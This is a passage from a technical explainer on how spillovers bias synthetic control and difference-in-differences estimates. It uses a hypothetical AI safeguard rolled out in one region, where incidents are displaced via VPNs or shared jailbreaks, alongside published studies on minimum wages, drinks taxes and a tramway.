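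In the 100-hour example, suppose the restricted sites counted hours by IP address. All 50 of their hours would disappear from the treated state's total: the 10 that stopped, the 10 that moved to other sites and the 30 that continued through VPNs. Those 30 would be counted wherever the VPN servers were. If the servers were in states without a law, the donors' figures would rise even though nobody living there had changed their behaviour. The rise might be too small to matter if spread over many large states, but it could be substantial in a small state where a popular VPN company keeps its servers.

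Comscore's panel avoids this because it ties each device to a home location that stays the same when the owner turns on a VPN. Brown and colleagues prefer it to Google's data partly for this reason. The falls of about half in searches for Pornhub and in time spent there are weaker confirmation of each other than they seem, because Google counts searches by apparent location while Comscore counts minutes by home location.

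In the four-region example, suppose the safeguard only relocates incidents. It applies to anyone whose IP address is in A. The people behind 8 of A's 40 incidents per 100,000 users switch to a VPN that connects through B and carry on as before. A's rate falls to 32, B's rises to 48, and C's and D's stay at 40. Anyone looking only at A would see a 20 percent improvement, but the four rates still add up to 160, and the safeguard has prevented no harm.

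A direct effect of −8 is correct for incidents recorded in A. The spillover effect on B is +8 and the total effect is zero. If the company counted incidents by where the user lives, A and B would both stay at 40, and all three effects would be zero. The direct effect changes because the two counts define the outcome differently. The total effect is the same under both, so it is the safer figure to report when the company can't tell where its users are. But the total is also wrong if the VPN server is outside all four regions, because the 8 incidents then drop out of the count.

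A company can reduce the problem by assigning each account to the region where it was mostly active before anyone knew the safeguard was coming. Turning on a VPN later then doesn't change the account's assigned region. This doesn't work for people who open a new account through a VPN, or who buy one that already appears to be foreign, as scientists in restricted countries could. A jump in new accounts in B just after the safeguard starts in A would be a reason to suspect that B is no longer a clean donor.

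## What an affected donor does to the estimate

When the safeguard in region A changes the number of incidents in B, C or D, synthetic A changes too, and the estimate moves with it. A few lines of algebra give the size of the error. Write $s_{jt}$ for the spillover effect on donor $j$ in period $t$. Once the safeguard has started, each region's recorded outcome is its counterfactual plus whatever the safeguard did there:

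$$Y_{1t} = y_{1t}(0) + \tau_t, \qquad Y_{jt} = y_{jt}(0) + s_{jt} \quad \text{for each donor } j.$$

Substituting both into the synthetic control estimate gives

$$\hat{\tau}_t = \tau_t + \Big( y_{1t}(0) - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j y_{jt}(0) \Big) - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j s_{jt}.$$

The bracket is the gap that would have appeared if no region had the safeguard. If the fit is perfect and carries over to the later period, the bracket is zero, which leaves

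$$\hat{\tau}_t = \tau_t - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j s_{jt}.$$

The estimate is the direct effect minus the contamination, which is the weighted sum of the donors' spillover effects. Di Stefano and Mellace derive this formula as a step towards their correction, and Cao and Dowd give the same expression for the bias of ordinary synthetic control. The formula applies to each period separately, so the contamination can grow or fade as people learn to get around a safeguard.

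### Displaced harm and shared benefits

In the earlier case, the safeguard stops 10 incidents in A, but 4 of them move to B. This raises B to 44 and synthetic A to 0.5 × 44 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 = 42. The estimate is then 30 − 42 = −12, which overstates the reduction of 10 in A because the incidents that moved to B raised synthetic A by 2.

Now suppose nobody moves, and the safeguard also prevents 4 incidents in B, perhaps because fewer examples of misuse circulate there. Synthetic A falls to 38 and the estimate is −8, which this time understates the safeguard's effect.

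The table adds the relocation case from the previous section, in which 8 incidents move from A to B and the safeguard prevents no incidents. In the last column, every donor has a weight of one third, as in difference-in-differences.

| What the safeguard does | Incidents in A, B, C, D | Direct effect | Total effect | Synthetic control | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects A only | 30, 40, 40, 40 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
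| Displaces 4 incidents to B | 30, 44, 40, 40 | −10 | −6 | −12 | −11.3 |
| Also prevents 4 in B | 30, 36, 40, 40 | −10 | −14 | −8 | −8.7 |
| Moves 8 incidents from A to B | 32, 48, 40, 40 | −8 | 0 | −12 | −10.7 |

For a given direct effect, each incident displaced to B makes the total effect worse by 1 but the estimate better by 0.5. Suppose a company used synthetic control to choose between two filters with the same direct effect, one that displaces 4 incidents to B and one that prevents 4 more there. It would pick the first, which is the worse filter. The relocation case gives an estimate of −12, the same as for a safeguard that prevented 6 incidents.

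The size of the error from an affected donor is its weight times the spillover effect on it. If the 4 displaced incidents had gone to D, which has a weight of 0.2, the estimate would have been −10.8. A donor with zero weight adds no error, however large the spillover. If only such donors are affected, the estimate of the direct effect is correct, but it still leaves out the harm that moved to them.

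Region size also matters because the outcome is a rate. Suppose B has a tenth as many users as A. The same 4 incidents per 100,000 users in A become 40 per 100,000 in B, so B's rate rises from 40 to 80. Synthetic A rises to 60, and the estimate is −30, although the safeguard's direct effect is −10.

These signs hold when no weight is negative. Some newer versions of the method, such as generalized synthetic control, allow negative weights. Harm displaced to a donor with a negative weight makes the safeguard look worse, so Di Stefano and Mellace advise checking such weights.

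The formula assumes perfect fit, but it gives a good idea of the error even when the fit is imperfect. Cao and Dowd simulated data with a true effect of 5 and a spillover effect of 3 on a third of the donors, so the spillover effect averaged about 1 across all donors. When the underlying factors were stable, ordinary synthetic control underestimated the true effect by 0.8 to 1.5, depending on the number of units and periods. With two thirds of the donors affected, it underestimated it by 1.9 to 2.4.

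An analyst may not know whether spillovers raise or lower the outcome in the donors. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) returns to a study of car theft in Buenos Aires after a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in 1994, when some blocks received police protection. Thieves might have moved to nearby blocks, or the police might have deterred them there too. In a comparison with those nearby blocks, displacement would exaggerate the effect of protection, while deterrence would hide part of it.

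### Why synthetic control is especially exposed

Difference-in-differences weights donors equally, so the contamination is the average of their spillover effects, and a large donor pool dilutes it. If spillover adds 4 incidents per 100,000 users to just one of thirty donors, the estimate is off by only 0.13. If synthetic control gives that donor half the weight, its estimate is off by 2, however many other donors are in the pool.

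Concentrated weights can also make the estimate more accurate. When the incidents go to D, synthetic control gives −10.8, closer to the truth than the −11.3 from equal weights. The method is risky because the donors with large weights also tend to be the ones that receive the spillovers.

Synthetic control gives more weight to donors whose past outcomes moved with the treated unit's. Outcomes in different places often move together because people, money and information pass between them, and an intervention's effects can spread the same way. If users in treated region A and donor region B share a language and read the same forums, they will pick up the same jailbreaks at about the same time, so B gets a large weight. But when someone in A posts a way round the safeguard on those forums, users in B can read it too.

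The standard example is Austria, which has the largest weight, 0.42, in the synthetic West Germany that Abadie and colleagues built to study reunification. Austria shares a language, a border and close economic ties with West Germany, and Abadie and colleagues suspected that reunification drew demand and investment away from Austria and towards East Germany. If so, for every 100 dollars of output per head that Austria lost, the estimate understates West Germany's loss per head by 42 dollars.

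Cao and Dowd simulated the problem with one treated unit and nine donors scattered on a map. They set the spillover effect at 3 for the nearest donor and made it shrink with distance, then varied how much a unit's location determined its sensitivity to shared shocks. The two nearest donors together received 24 percent of the weight when location had no effect on sensitivity and 73 percent when location fully determined it. In the second case, the two farthest donors received about 1 percent. Under the contamination formula, those average weights would make the estimate of a true effect of 5 about 1.2 too low in the first case and 2.2 too low in the second. The simulation used a single artificial map, and Cao and Dowd offer it as an illustration of the risk.

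Their reanalysis of California's cigarette tax suggests the risk is real. Nevada had a heavy weight in the usual synthetic California, and they estimate that its cigarette sales rose significantly in the first two years after the tax. Allowing for spillovers reduces the estimated fall in California's sales in each of the first four years.

Pre-treatment fit cannot be used to detect this problem, because it is the same in all four rows of the table, which differ only after the safeguard starts. Adding a close neighbour to the donor pool can improve the fit while increasing contamination.

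### What happens to the placebo test

The placebo test compares A's gap with the gaps in regions that never had the safeguard. Spillovers distort both sides of that comparison.

In the displacement case, A's gap is −12. Suppose the analyst runs the placebo on B, and the best match for B's past is half A and half C. Synthetic B has 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 35 incidents against a real figure of 44, so the placebo gap is +9. The safeguard raised incidents in B by only 4, and the other 5 come from the fall in A, which makes up half of synthetic B. A's gap of 12 no longer looks unusual when a region without the safeguard has a gap of 9.

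When benefits spill over, the placebo test loses power because A's own gap shrinks while some of the placebo gaps widen. Cao and Dowd measured this loss in simulations with 30 or 50 units, a true effect of 5 and spillover effects of 3. The test detected the effect in 91 to 97 percent of runs without spillovers, 43 to 50 percent with a third of the donors affected, and 26 to 38 percent with two thirds affected.

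False alarms changed less. When the true effect was zero, the test should have given a significant result in about 5 percent of runs, and with two thirds of the donors affected, it gave one in 6 to 15 percent. So a company that finds no significant effect has learned little if its safeguard could plausibly have helped the donors too.

### A shift that no choice of weights can detect

If the analyst suspects that B is contaminated, they can shift weight to C and D and see whether the estimate changes. This can reveal a donor that differs from the others, but not an effect that all the donors share.

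Suppose the safeguard prevents 10 incidents in A and 4 in each of the donors B, C and D, leaving 30 incidents in A and 36 in each donor. Any weighted average of the donors is therefore 36, and the estimate is 30 − 36 = −6 whatever the weights. An analyst who dropped each donor in turn, a common robustness check, would get −6 every time and might be reassured, although the true effect is −10.

The general result takes one line to prove. Add any number $\delta$ to the direct effect and to every donor's spillover effect. The estimate becomes

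$$(\tau_t + \delta) - \sum_{j} w_j (s_{jt} + \delta) = \tau_t - \sum_j w_j s_{jt} + \delta \Big( 1 - \sum_j w_j \Big) = \tau_t - \sum_j w_j s_{jt},$$

because the weights sum to one. Wei (2026), in *Learning About Treatment Effects in Panels Under Unknown Interference*, uses this result to mark the limit of what comparisons between units can establish. The same data, 30 incidents in A and 36 in each donor, fit all of these accounts:

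| Incidents in every region without the safeguard | Direct effect on A | Spillover effect on each donor | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −10 | −4 | −22 |
| 36 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 30 | 0 | +6 | +18 |

In the first account the safeguard prevented 22 incidents. In the third it did nothing in A and caused 18 elsewhere.

Wei also explains that several sets of weights together can show how donors' spillover effects differ, but cannot identify the direct effect. Suppose each donor would be a valid comparison on its own, as in this example, where all four regions would have had 40 incidents without the safeguard. When the safeguard displaces 4 incidents to B, comparing A with B gives −14, while comparing A with C or D gives −10. The analyst learns that B's spillover effect is 4 higher than C's and D's. But B may have gained 4 incidents while C and D were unaffected, which makes the direct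 effect −10, or B may have been unaffected while C and D each lost 4, which makes it −14. The three donors give three comparisons for four unknowns, the direct effect and three spillover effects, and further sets of weights only recombine those comparisons.

Knowing that one of these donors was unaffected would settle the question. Without that knowledge, correcting the estimate with linear equations also fails. Cao and Dowd show that their equations have no unique solution if the spillover effect is the same on every donor. Restrictions on the size or direction of the spillovers can limit the shift in the estimate but not remove it.

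A common shift is easier to imagine for an online product than for cigarettes, because a published workaround or a company's decision to apply A's rule everywhere can reach every region at once.

A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing except the safeguard would have changed the number of incidents, and donors are used to avoid that assumption. If every region had 40 incidents before the safeguard, and A now has 30 while the others have 36, the comparison puts the effect at −10 in A and −4 in the other regions. In the jailbreak example, A went from 40 incidents to 43 in the month its safeguard started, but it would have had 53 without the safeguard. The comparison would put the effect at +3, when it was actually −10.

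Forecasting each region's outcome from its own past is a more careful version of the same idea. Celli and colleagues show that forecasts can recover the effects even when the intervention has reached every unit. This assumes that untreated outcomes stay stable and predictable, which is hard to defend when estimating long-term effects.

### The same limit in difference-in-differences

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove the matching result for two groups and two periods. They let any unit affect any other, in any way. Call the average effect on the treated group $\tau^1$ and the average spillover effect on the control group $\tau^0$. Both compare what happened with what would have happened if nobody had the treatment. Parallel trends now means that, with no treatment anywhere, both groups would have changed by the same amount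 $g$. The treated group therefore changes by $g + \tau^1$ and the control group by $g + \tau^0$, and the difference is

$$(g + \tau^1) - (g + \tau^0) = \tau^1 - \tau^0.$$

Infinitely many pairs of effects fit any given estimate. An estimate of zero could mean that the treatment did nothing, or that it changed both groups equally. A positive estimate shows only that $\tau^1$ is larger than $\tau^0$, and both could be negative.

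With several treated units, $\tau^1$ also includes their effects on one another. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) separates out these effects, and notes that spillovers on the controls pull the estimate towards zero when they have the same sign as the effect on the treated. Random assignment does not prevent this bias. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) gives an example in which a simple comparison of treated and untreated people would suggest that a programme had no effect, because it had also affected the untreated through their siblings.

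Mealli and Viviens apply their result to David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known study of the minimum wage. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the increase. Average full-time-equivalent employment per restaurant rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in eastern Pennsylvania. The difference-in-differences estimate is 0.59 + 2.16 = 2.75 extra workers per restaurant, and Card and Krueger concluded that the higher minimum wage had raised employment.

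Almost four fifths of that 2.75 comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. If some Pennsylvanians looked for better-paid work in New Jersey, its law could have caused part of that fall. The figures are even consistent with a law that reduced employment by 1 worker per restaurant in New Jersey and 3.75 in Pennsylvania. Mealli and Viviens don't show that the law affected Pennsylvania. They cite other research that finds minimum wages affecting neighbouring areas, with commuting as a main channel, and argue that the original conclusion needs an assumption about Pennsylvania that the data can't supply.

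They offer two such assumptions, the first about the direction of the spillover. If a safeguard can only have raised incidents among the donors, then a difference-in-differences estimate of −12 means that the safeguard prevented at most 12 incidents in the treated region, and possibly far fewer.

The second assumption is that the effect on the treated group is larger in size than the effect on the controls, so the estimate at least has the right sign. Mealli and Viviens find this reasoning in Zachary Bleemer's 2022 study of California's ban on affirmative action in university admissions. The control group, students who were not from underrepresented minorities, was about four times as large as the treated group, so the average effect on it should have been smaller.

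For an AI safeguard, the second assumption can fail when harm crosses borders. Suppose the safeguard prevents 10 scams per 100,000 users that people in A would have carried out against people in B, and the company counts incidents where the victim lives. A's rate stays at 40 and B's falls to 30. Difference-in-differences gives +3.3 and synthetic control gives +5, so both methods wrongly indicate that the safeguard increased incidents.

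## Choosing and screening the donor regions

An analyst who suspects that region A's safeguard has changed the number of incidents in region B can leave B out of the donor pool. A synthetic control built only from donors believed to be unaffected by the safeguard is called a restricted synthetic control. If those donors are in fact unaffected, spillover does not contaminate the synthetic control, whatever weights they receive.

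In the displacement case, 4 incidents move from A to B, and synthetic control with all three donors gives −12 instead of the correct −10. Suppose that without B the best match for A's past is 60% C and 40% D. Both have 40 incidents, so synthetic A has 40 and the estimate is −10.

### What dropping a donor costs

B had half the weight because its past helped to match A's. Dropping it may do no harm in an ordinary month. But if the jailbreak also arrives, adding 13 incidents in A, 20 in B, 10 in C and none in D, A records 43 incidents and would have had 53 without the safeguard. The true effect is therefore −10. Without B, synthetic A has only 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 incidents, so the estimate is −3. No other weighting of C and D can reach 53, because neither region has more than 50 incidents. With B in the pool, the estimate is −12 with or without the jailbreak.

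Dropping B therefore removes an error of 2 incidents but adds an error of 7 in a bad month. A donor is worth dropping when its weight times its spillover effect exceeds the mismatch that dropping it creates. The analyst can partly judge that mismatch by comparing the pre-treatment fit with and without the donor. If the fit hardly changes, the other donors can replace the dropped donor, at least for the kinds of shock that had already occurred. Austria, the most heavily weighted donor for West Germany, is a harder case.

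Dropping B also doubles D's weight from 0.2 to 0.4, so a spillover to D that the analyst missed now adds twice as much bias. The placebo test gets weaker too, since three regions can't give a p-value below 1/3. *Spillover-Aware Synthetic Control (SPILLSYNTH)*, part of the documentation for the synthetic control package mlsynth, similarly argues against dropping donors because contaminated donors are often the most informative ones, and a smaller pool increases the worst-case bias if the analyst is wrong about where the effect spreads. Di Stefano and Mellace's inclusive method keeps contaminated donors and corrects for the spillover.

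A restricted synthetic control needs unaffected donors, so it can't be built if the safeguard affects every region. But sometimes most of the spillover falls on one or two donors. For California's tobacco programme, the tutorial *Bayesian Spatial Synthetic Control in Python* estimates a spillover effect on Nevada 11 times the size of the next-largest.

### Drawing up the list

The choice of donor regions should depend on how the effect could spread. The effect of a tax on something heavy and cheap spreads mainly through shoppers who drive a short distance to avoid it. Philadelphia began taxing sweetened drinks in January 2017. Fernández-Morales, Oganisian and Lee (2025), in *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators in the presence of spillovers*, show that sales at large general stores then fell in the city and rose in the areas bordering it. Baltimore is an attractive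 donor because its population resembles Philadelphia's, it is much further away than the bordering areas, and it showed no obvious spillover.

Many studies simply drop the treated unit's immediate neighbours. Fernández-Morales and colleagues point out that this can miss places that are affected without sharing a border. For an online product the rule is worse still, because a region on another continent can be A's closest neighbour if a popular VPN service keeps its servers there. The company probably has better measures than distance in its own records from before the safeguard:

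- the share of A's accounts that were also active in each other region;
- how often the same jailbreak turned up in A and in another region, and how many days apart, which picks up shared languages and forums;
- the share of incidents involving a user in A and a victim elsewhere, which will tend to be high where trade and family ties are strong;
- whether another region runs on the same filter and settings, so that an engineer who adjusts them for A also changes them there.

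Any of these can rank the donors, but the analyst still has to decide how many to drop. Fernández-Morales and colleagues advise erring on the side of dropping more, because in their simulations missing a contaminated donor did more harm than losing a few clean ones. They add that this requires a large pool. With only three donors, it could leave nothing that resembles A.

The analyst should fix the donor list, with a reason for each exclusion, before seeing any outcomes from after the start date. Otherwise, they could find a reasonable argument for whichever list gives the estimate they prefer. In the displacement case, the estimate is −12 with every donor, −10 without B, and −12.5 if the analyst drops D instead and scales up the other two weights.

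Honest analysts can also bias the estimate if they drop every donor whose incidents rose after the safeguard started, assuming that displaced users went there. Some of those rises will be due to chance, so the remaining donors will disproportionately be those where chance lowered incidents. The synthetic region's incident level will then be too low, and the safeguard will look less effective than it was.

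### Groups that do not affect one another

Dropping donors is easier to defend when the units fall into natural groups. Grossi, Mariani and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Direct and spillover effects of a new tramway line* to study how a light rail line in Florence affected shops. The treated unit was a street on the line and the outcome was its retail density. The line could also affect nearby streets, which would usually be the natural comparison, because a tram stop could draw customers away from their shops or bring passengers who then walk there.

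They assumed partial interference, meaning that streets in the same neighbourhood may affect one another but streets in different neighbourhoods do not. Under this assumption, no other street in the treated neighbourhood can be a donor, but streets in the rest of the city can. They also excluded adjacent areas to limit contamination further. In a large city, the remaining pool can still be big enough for a placebo test. With 30 donor streets, for example, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/31.

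The same donors can then be used to estimate spillover onto neighbouring streets. Grossi and colleagues defined a direct effect on the street with the tram and spillover effects on the other streets in its neighbourhood. An analyst can estimate these effects by giving each of those streets its own synthetic control. In the four-region example, suppose A and B form one group and C and D form another. When 4 incidents move to B, a synthetic A made from C and D gives a direct effect of 30 − 40 = −10, and a synthetic B made from the same two regions gives a spillover effect of 44 − 40 = +4. The total effect is their sum, −6. A company that drops B from the donor pool should therefore keep collecting B's data, because it needs them to estimate the spillover.

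Grossi and colleagues also defined an "unrealized" spillover effect, the effect on the treated street if the city had put the tram on another street in the same neighbourhood instead. For the safeguard, this would be the effect on A of treating only B. This effect matters to a company deciding where to introduce the safeguard first, but it can't be observed. Any estimate has to use B's response to A's safeguard and assume that A would have responded to B's in the same way.

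This design depends on the borders between groups. If a shopkeeper closed a shop in a distant neighbourhood to open one beside the tram, the tramway would have reduced retail density in the donor pool, and the estimated benefit would be too large. In a later study of the same tram line, *Spatial vertical regression for spatial panel data*, Grossi, Mattei and Papadogeorgou (2025) relied less on a fixed boundary around the affected area. They used a Gaussian process to estimate how the effect on businesses varied with distance from the tram stops, assuming that nearby places tend to have similar outcomes. Their comparison still needs control areas that the tram did not affect.

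### Screening donors with a forecast

When a platform has a thousand markets, analysts can't justify including each one as a donor by hand. For such cases, O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2025) propose a screen in *Spillover detection for donor selection in synthetic control models*, which Spotify funded. They use pre-intervention data to predict each donor's outcome just after the intervention, and exclude donors whose actual outcomes depart from the prediction.

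Their theorem sets out when such a prediction should succeed. Hidden factors drive every unit's outcome, as in the factor model, and each factor's next value depends on its current one. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The rules linking the factors to the outcomes, and to their own next values, do not change over time.
- The donors together carry full information about the factors, so that any movement in a factor shows up somewhere in the donor pool.

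Last month's donor outcomes can then stand in for last month's hidden factors, and each donor's expected outcome this month is a fixed function of those outcomes and the distribution of new shocks. If the intervention has not affected a donor, and the shocks to the hidden factors still follow their earlier distribution, a forecast from earlier data should be about right. A failed forecast means that the intervention affected the donor, the distribution of shocks changed, or both, but the screen attributes the failure to the intervention.

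In practice the analyst puts all the donors on a common scale and, using only periods before the start date, regresses each donor's outcome on every donor's outcome one period earlier. The forecast for donor $j$ in the first period after the start is

$$\hat{Y}_{j,T_0+1} = \rho_j + \sum_{k=2}^{J+1} \theta_{jk} Y_{k,T_0},$$

where $\rho_j$ and $\theta_{jk}$ are the fitted coefficients. All the outcomes on the right come from the last period before the intervention, so they are free of spillovers. The analyst then either keeps a chosen number of donors with the smallest forecast errors, or keeps every donor whose outcome falls inside a prediction interval. With a well-calibrated 95 percent interval, the second rule wrongly excludes about 5 percent of clean donors. A synthetic control built from the survivors gives the estimate.

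This procedure uses outcomes from after the start date, but only the donors' outcomes, and the analyst can publish the forecasting model and the cutoff in advance. It therefore conflicts less with the advice about fixing a list than it seems to.

O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee tested the screen on 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 donors. The true effect was 2, and 80 percent of the donors had a spillover effect of −2. Using every donor gave an average error of 1.6, as the contamination formula predicts (0.8 × 2). With low or medium noise in the donors, the screen did almost as well as knowing exactly which donors were clean. When the noise was about as large as the spillover, many contaminated donors passed the screen. Averaging the data over blocks of five periods before screening fixed this, though longer blocks leave more time for unrelated shocks to affect the data.

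These simulations leave out the main drawback of dropping donors. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024) specified in the preprint that every donor responded to the hidden factors exactly as the treated unit did, except in the runs that tested new shocks. Any ten clean donors would therefore match the treated unit about as well as any other ten.

They also tried the screen on the German reunification and California tobacco data, after adding a fake donor to each pool by copying the treated unit with some noise. Without screening, the copy took a large weight and pulled the estimate towards zero. The screen excluded it, and the results again resembled those of the original studies. However, a copy of West Germany carries the whole effect of reunification, so it should be far easier to detect than Austria, which may have been exposed to a fraction of it.

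The excluded donors can help correct the fitted weights, which can be wrong when the kept donors are noisy measures of the hidden factors, even if spillovers affect none of the kept donors. An analyst can first predict the kept donors from the excluded ones and then fit the treated unit to those predictions. Both steps use only data from before the intervention, so later spillovers do not affect the weights. In the simulations with medium noise, this correction removed the remaining bias when the analyst had kept the ten best-forecast donors.

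### How much error the screen can leave

If contaminated donors slip through, O’Riordan and Gilligan-Lee bound the resulting bias by

$$n \times \max_j |w_j| \times \max_j |s_j|,$$

where $n$ is the number of donors kept and $s_j$ is donor $j$'s spillover effect. The analyst doesn't know the spillover effects and has to supply a limit. With C and D kept at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a judgement that neither gained or lost more than 3 incidents, the bound is 2 × 0.6 × 3 = 3.6. For ordinary synthetic control it is looser than it needs to be. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the contamination is an average of the spillover effects, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which here is 3.

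Wrongly excluding clean donors causes bias only if the remaining donors no longer capture some hidden factor. The bound for this error has the same form, but it replaces the spillover effect with the largest change in any excluded donor's average outcome from before the intervention to after it, which the analyst can calculate from the data.

Both bounds apply to the donors the screen happened to pick. The published intervals around the estimates are also conditional on that choice, so they omit the uncertainty that screening adds.

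### When a new shock arrives with the safeguard

The screen can fail badly if the jailbreak arrives in the first month of the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard affects only A, every region had 40 incidents beforehand, and the forecasts for B, C and D are all 40, with intervals from 35 to 45. After the jailbreak, B has 60 incidents and C has 50, so the screen rejects both. It keeps only D, which still has 40 because the jailbreak had no effect there. A has 43 incidents, so the estimate is 43 − 40 = +3, and the safeguard seems to have increased incidents. Synthetic control without the screen would have given the correct estimate, −10.

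The bound for wrongly excluded donors does show that the estimate may be unreliable. One donor remains, with a weight of 1, and the largest change among the excluded donors is 20 incidents, so the bias could be as large as 20 incidents. The true effect then lies between −17 and +23, a range that is correct but too wide to be of much use.

Suppose the company releases a new model everywhere in the same month, adding 10 incidents in every region. Every donor misses its forecast by the same amount, so the interval rule rejects them all, although any weighted average of them would have given the right estimate. The other rule still returns as many donors as the analyst asked for, but it ranks them almost entirely by noise. A workaround that spread from A and added 10 incidents in each of B, C and D would produce the same donor data, and in that case rejecting every donor would be right. The screen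 can detect a change shared by all the donors, which comparing them with one another can't do, but it can't show whether the safeguard caused the change.

O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee demonstrate a version of this failure. When they shifted the shocks to one hidden factor at the time of the intervention, the screen excluded clean donors that depended on that factor, which biased the estimate. When the shift came slightly later, the estimate was unbiased because the screen had already finished and the remaining donors accounted for the shock as usual. A company can apply this result by not starting a safeguard in the month it releases a new model.

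### Spillovers that build up slowly

The forecast also assumes that the spillover arrives at once. Spillover through VPNs might meet this assumption, since Italian searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ChatGPT ban. But a jailbreak that spreads from forum to forum over three months would barely show in the first month. Repeating the forecast for later months doesn't help much, because each forecast then starts from contaminated data and detects only the latest month's growth in the spillover.

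mlsynth's *Spillover-Detecting Synthetic Control (SPOTSYNTH)* therefore uses a different test by default. It predicts each donor's whole path after the intervention from the movements that the other donors share, and flags donors that stray from it. The documentation compares the two tests on simulated data. The scores below are the probability that a contaminated donor looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

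| Test | 30% of donors affected, suddenly | 30%, gradually | 80%, suddenly | 80%, gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the first period | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Comparison with the other donors | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Comparing donors with one another works very well when most of them are clean. When most are contaminated, the test flags the clean donors as outliers instead. Neither test works when a spillover gradually spreads to most of the pool. If the spillover affects every donor equally, comparing them can't detect it at all, as Wei's result implies.

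### Shrinking weights instead of dropping donors

An analyst who is unsure about B may want an option between using all of it and none of it. Fernández-Morales and colleagues use a Bayesian model, in which the analyst first specifies a prior, a statement of how large each donor's weight is likely to be, and then revises it using the data. Their prior pulls the weights of risky donors towards zero.

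They begin by giving each donor a score,

$$u_j = \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \lVert X_j - X_1 \rVert} + (1 - \kappa) \cdot \frac{d_j}{d_{\max}}.$$

The first term is high when the donor's characteristics $X_j$, such as income and population density, are close to the treated unit's. The second is high when the donor is far from the treated unit. Here $d_j$ is the distance between the two, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between units. The analyst chooses $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, to set how much similarity counts relative to distance.

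In the version called the distance horseshoe, the weight on donor $j$ has the prior

$$w_j \sim \text{Normal}(0,\ \phi \lambda_j^2 \zeta^2), \qquad \lambda_j \sim \text{Half-Cauchy}(0, u_j).$$

Here $\phi$ is the variance of the outcome's noise and $\zeta$ sets the overall shrinkage for all donors. Each donor's own term, $\lambda_j$, tends to be small when the donor's score is low, which keeps its weight near zero. But the half-Cauchy distribution has a long tail, so a low-scoring donor can still get a large weight if it tracks the treated unit well enough. The weights can be negative and needn't sum to one.

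The other version, the distance spike-and-slab, is Bayesian but still drops donors, because it sets the weight to exactly zero for every donor whose score is below a cutoff.

The choice of $\kappa$ can reverse the ranking. Suppose B scores 0.9 for similarity and 0.1 for distance, while D scores 0.4 and 0.8. With $\kappa = 0$, B's score is 0.1 and D's is 0.8, so the prior penalises B much more heavily. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the prior penalises them almost equally. With $\kappa = 1$, the prior favours B, the donor most likely to be contaminated.

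The simulations support this. Each of the 1,000 runs had 50 donors, 30 periods before treatment and a true effect of 5. The spillover effect was −3 at the treated unit's location, faded with distance, and reached between 0 and 30 percent of the donors. With $\kappa$ at 0 or 0.1, the 95 percent intervals from both versions contained the true effect about 95 percent of the time at every level of spillover. With $\kappa = 1$, coverage fell steadily as spillovers reached more donors, and both versions were at least as biased as methods that ignored spillovers.

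The spike-and-slab version excluded about 15 percent of donors and had the least bias as long as these included all the affected ones. Its bias grew when spillovers reached more donors than that. Ordinary synthetic control without the four nearest donors began to perform worse when spillovers reached more than 10 to 12.5 percent of the pool. The horseshoe has no such threshold, but it was more biased because it discounts affected donors rather than excluding them. All of these results come from simulations in which spillovers fade with distance, as the prior assumes. For an AI safeguard, the analyst would have to replace distance with something like the share of users two regions have in common, and a poor choice would shrink the weights of the wrong donors.

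For Philadelphia's drinks tax, Fernández-Morales and colleagues had 48 donor areas and data for 13 four-week periods before the tax began and 13 after. They measured average sales per store in units of 10,000 fluid ounces. Ordinary synthetic control estimated an average fall of 8.26 with all the donors, 9.81 with only the four bordering areas, and 7.25 without those four. If Philadelphians were shopping across the border, using the bordering areas as donors should exaggerate the fall, and the estimate was indeed largest with those areas alone. The horseshoe estimate rose from 7.48 at $\kappa = 0$ to 8.14 at $\kappa = 1$, as one would expect if favouring similar donors put weight back on the bordering areas. The spike-and-slab estimates stayed between 7.40 and 7.78.

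The estimated fall in sales got larger when the researchers raised the spike-and-slab cutoff to exclude more nearby areas, up to half the pool. This doesn't fit the account above, because removing donors that had gained Philadelphia's customers should have made the estimate smaller. They suggest that the model already gave the bordering areas little weight because other areas predicted Philadelphia better. That is plausible, but then the estimate probably changed because the pool lost useful donors, and the data can't separate that effect from spillovers. Every method found a substantial fall in sales, and the choice of donors mainly affects its size.

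The table sets out what the analyst has to know before using each method, and what might reveal that it has failed.

| Method | What the analyst has to know beforehand | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted pool from a list | Which donors the intervention could affect | Too long a list: pre-treatment fit gets worse. Too short: the estimate may move when the list is lengthened, but not if all donors share the spillover |
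| Groups, as in Grossi and colleagues | Where the borders between groups lie | Outcomes shift in the donor groups most closely linked to the treated one; a shift in all of them looks like a common shock |
| First-period forecast, as in O’Riordan and Gilligan-Lee | That spillovers start at once and no new shock arrives with them | Many donors fail together after a shock; slow spillovers give no sign in the first period |
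| Comparison with other donors, as in mlsynth | That most donors are clean | The flagged donors are those with the fewest links to the treated unit |
| Distance horseshoe, as in Fernández-Morales and colleagues | A measure that tracks the risk of spillover | The estimate drifts as $\kappa$ rises |
| Distance spike-and-slab, from the same study | That measure, and roughly what share of donors is affected | The estimate keeps moving as the cutoff rises, though lost fit can cause this too |

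## Correcting the estimate when the affected donors are known

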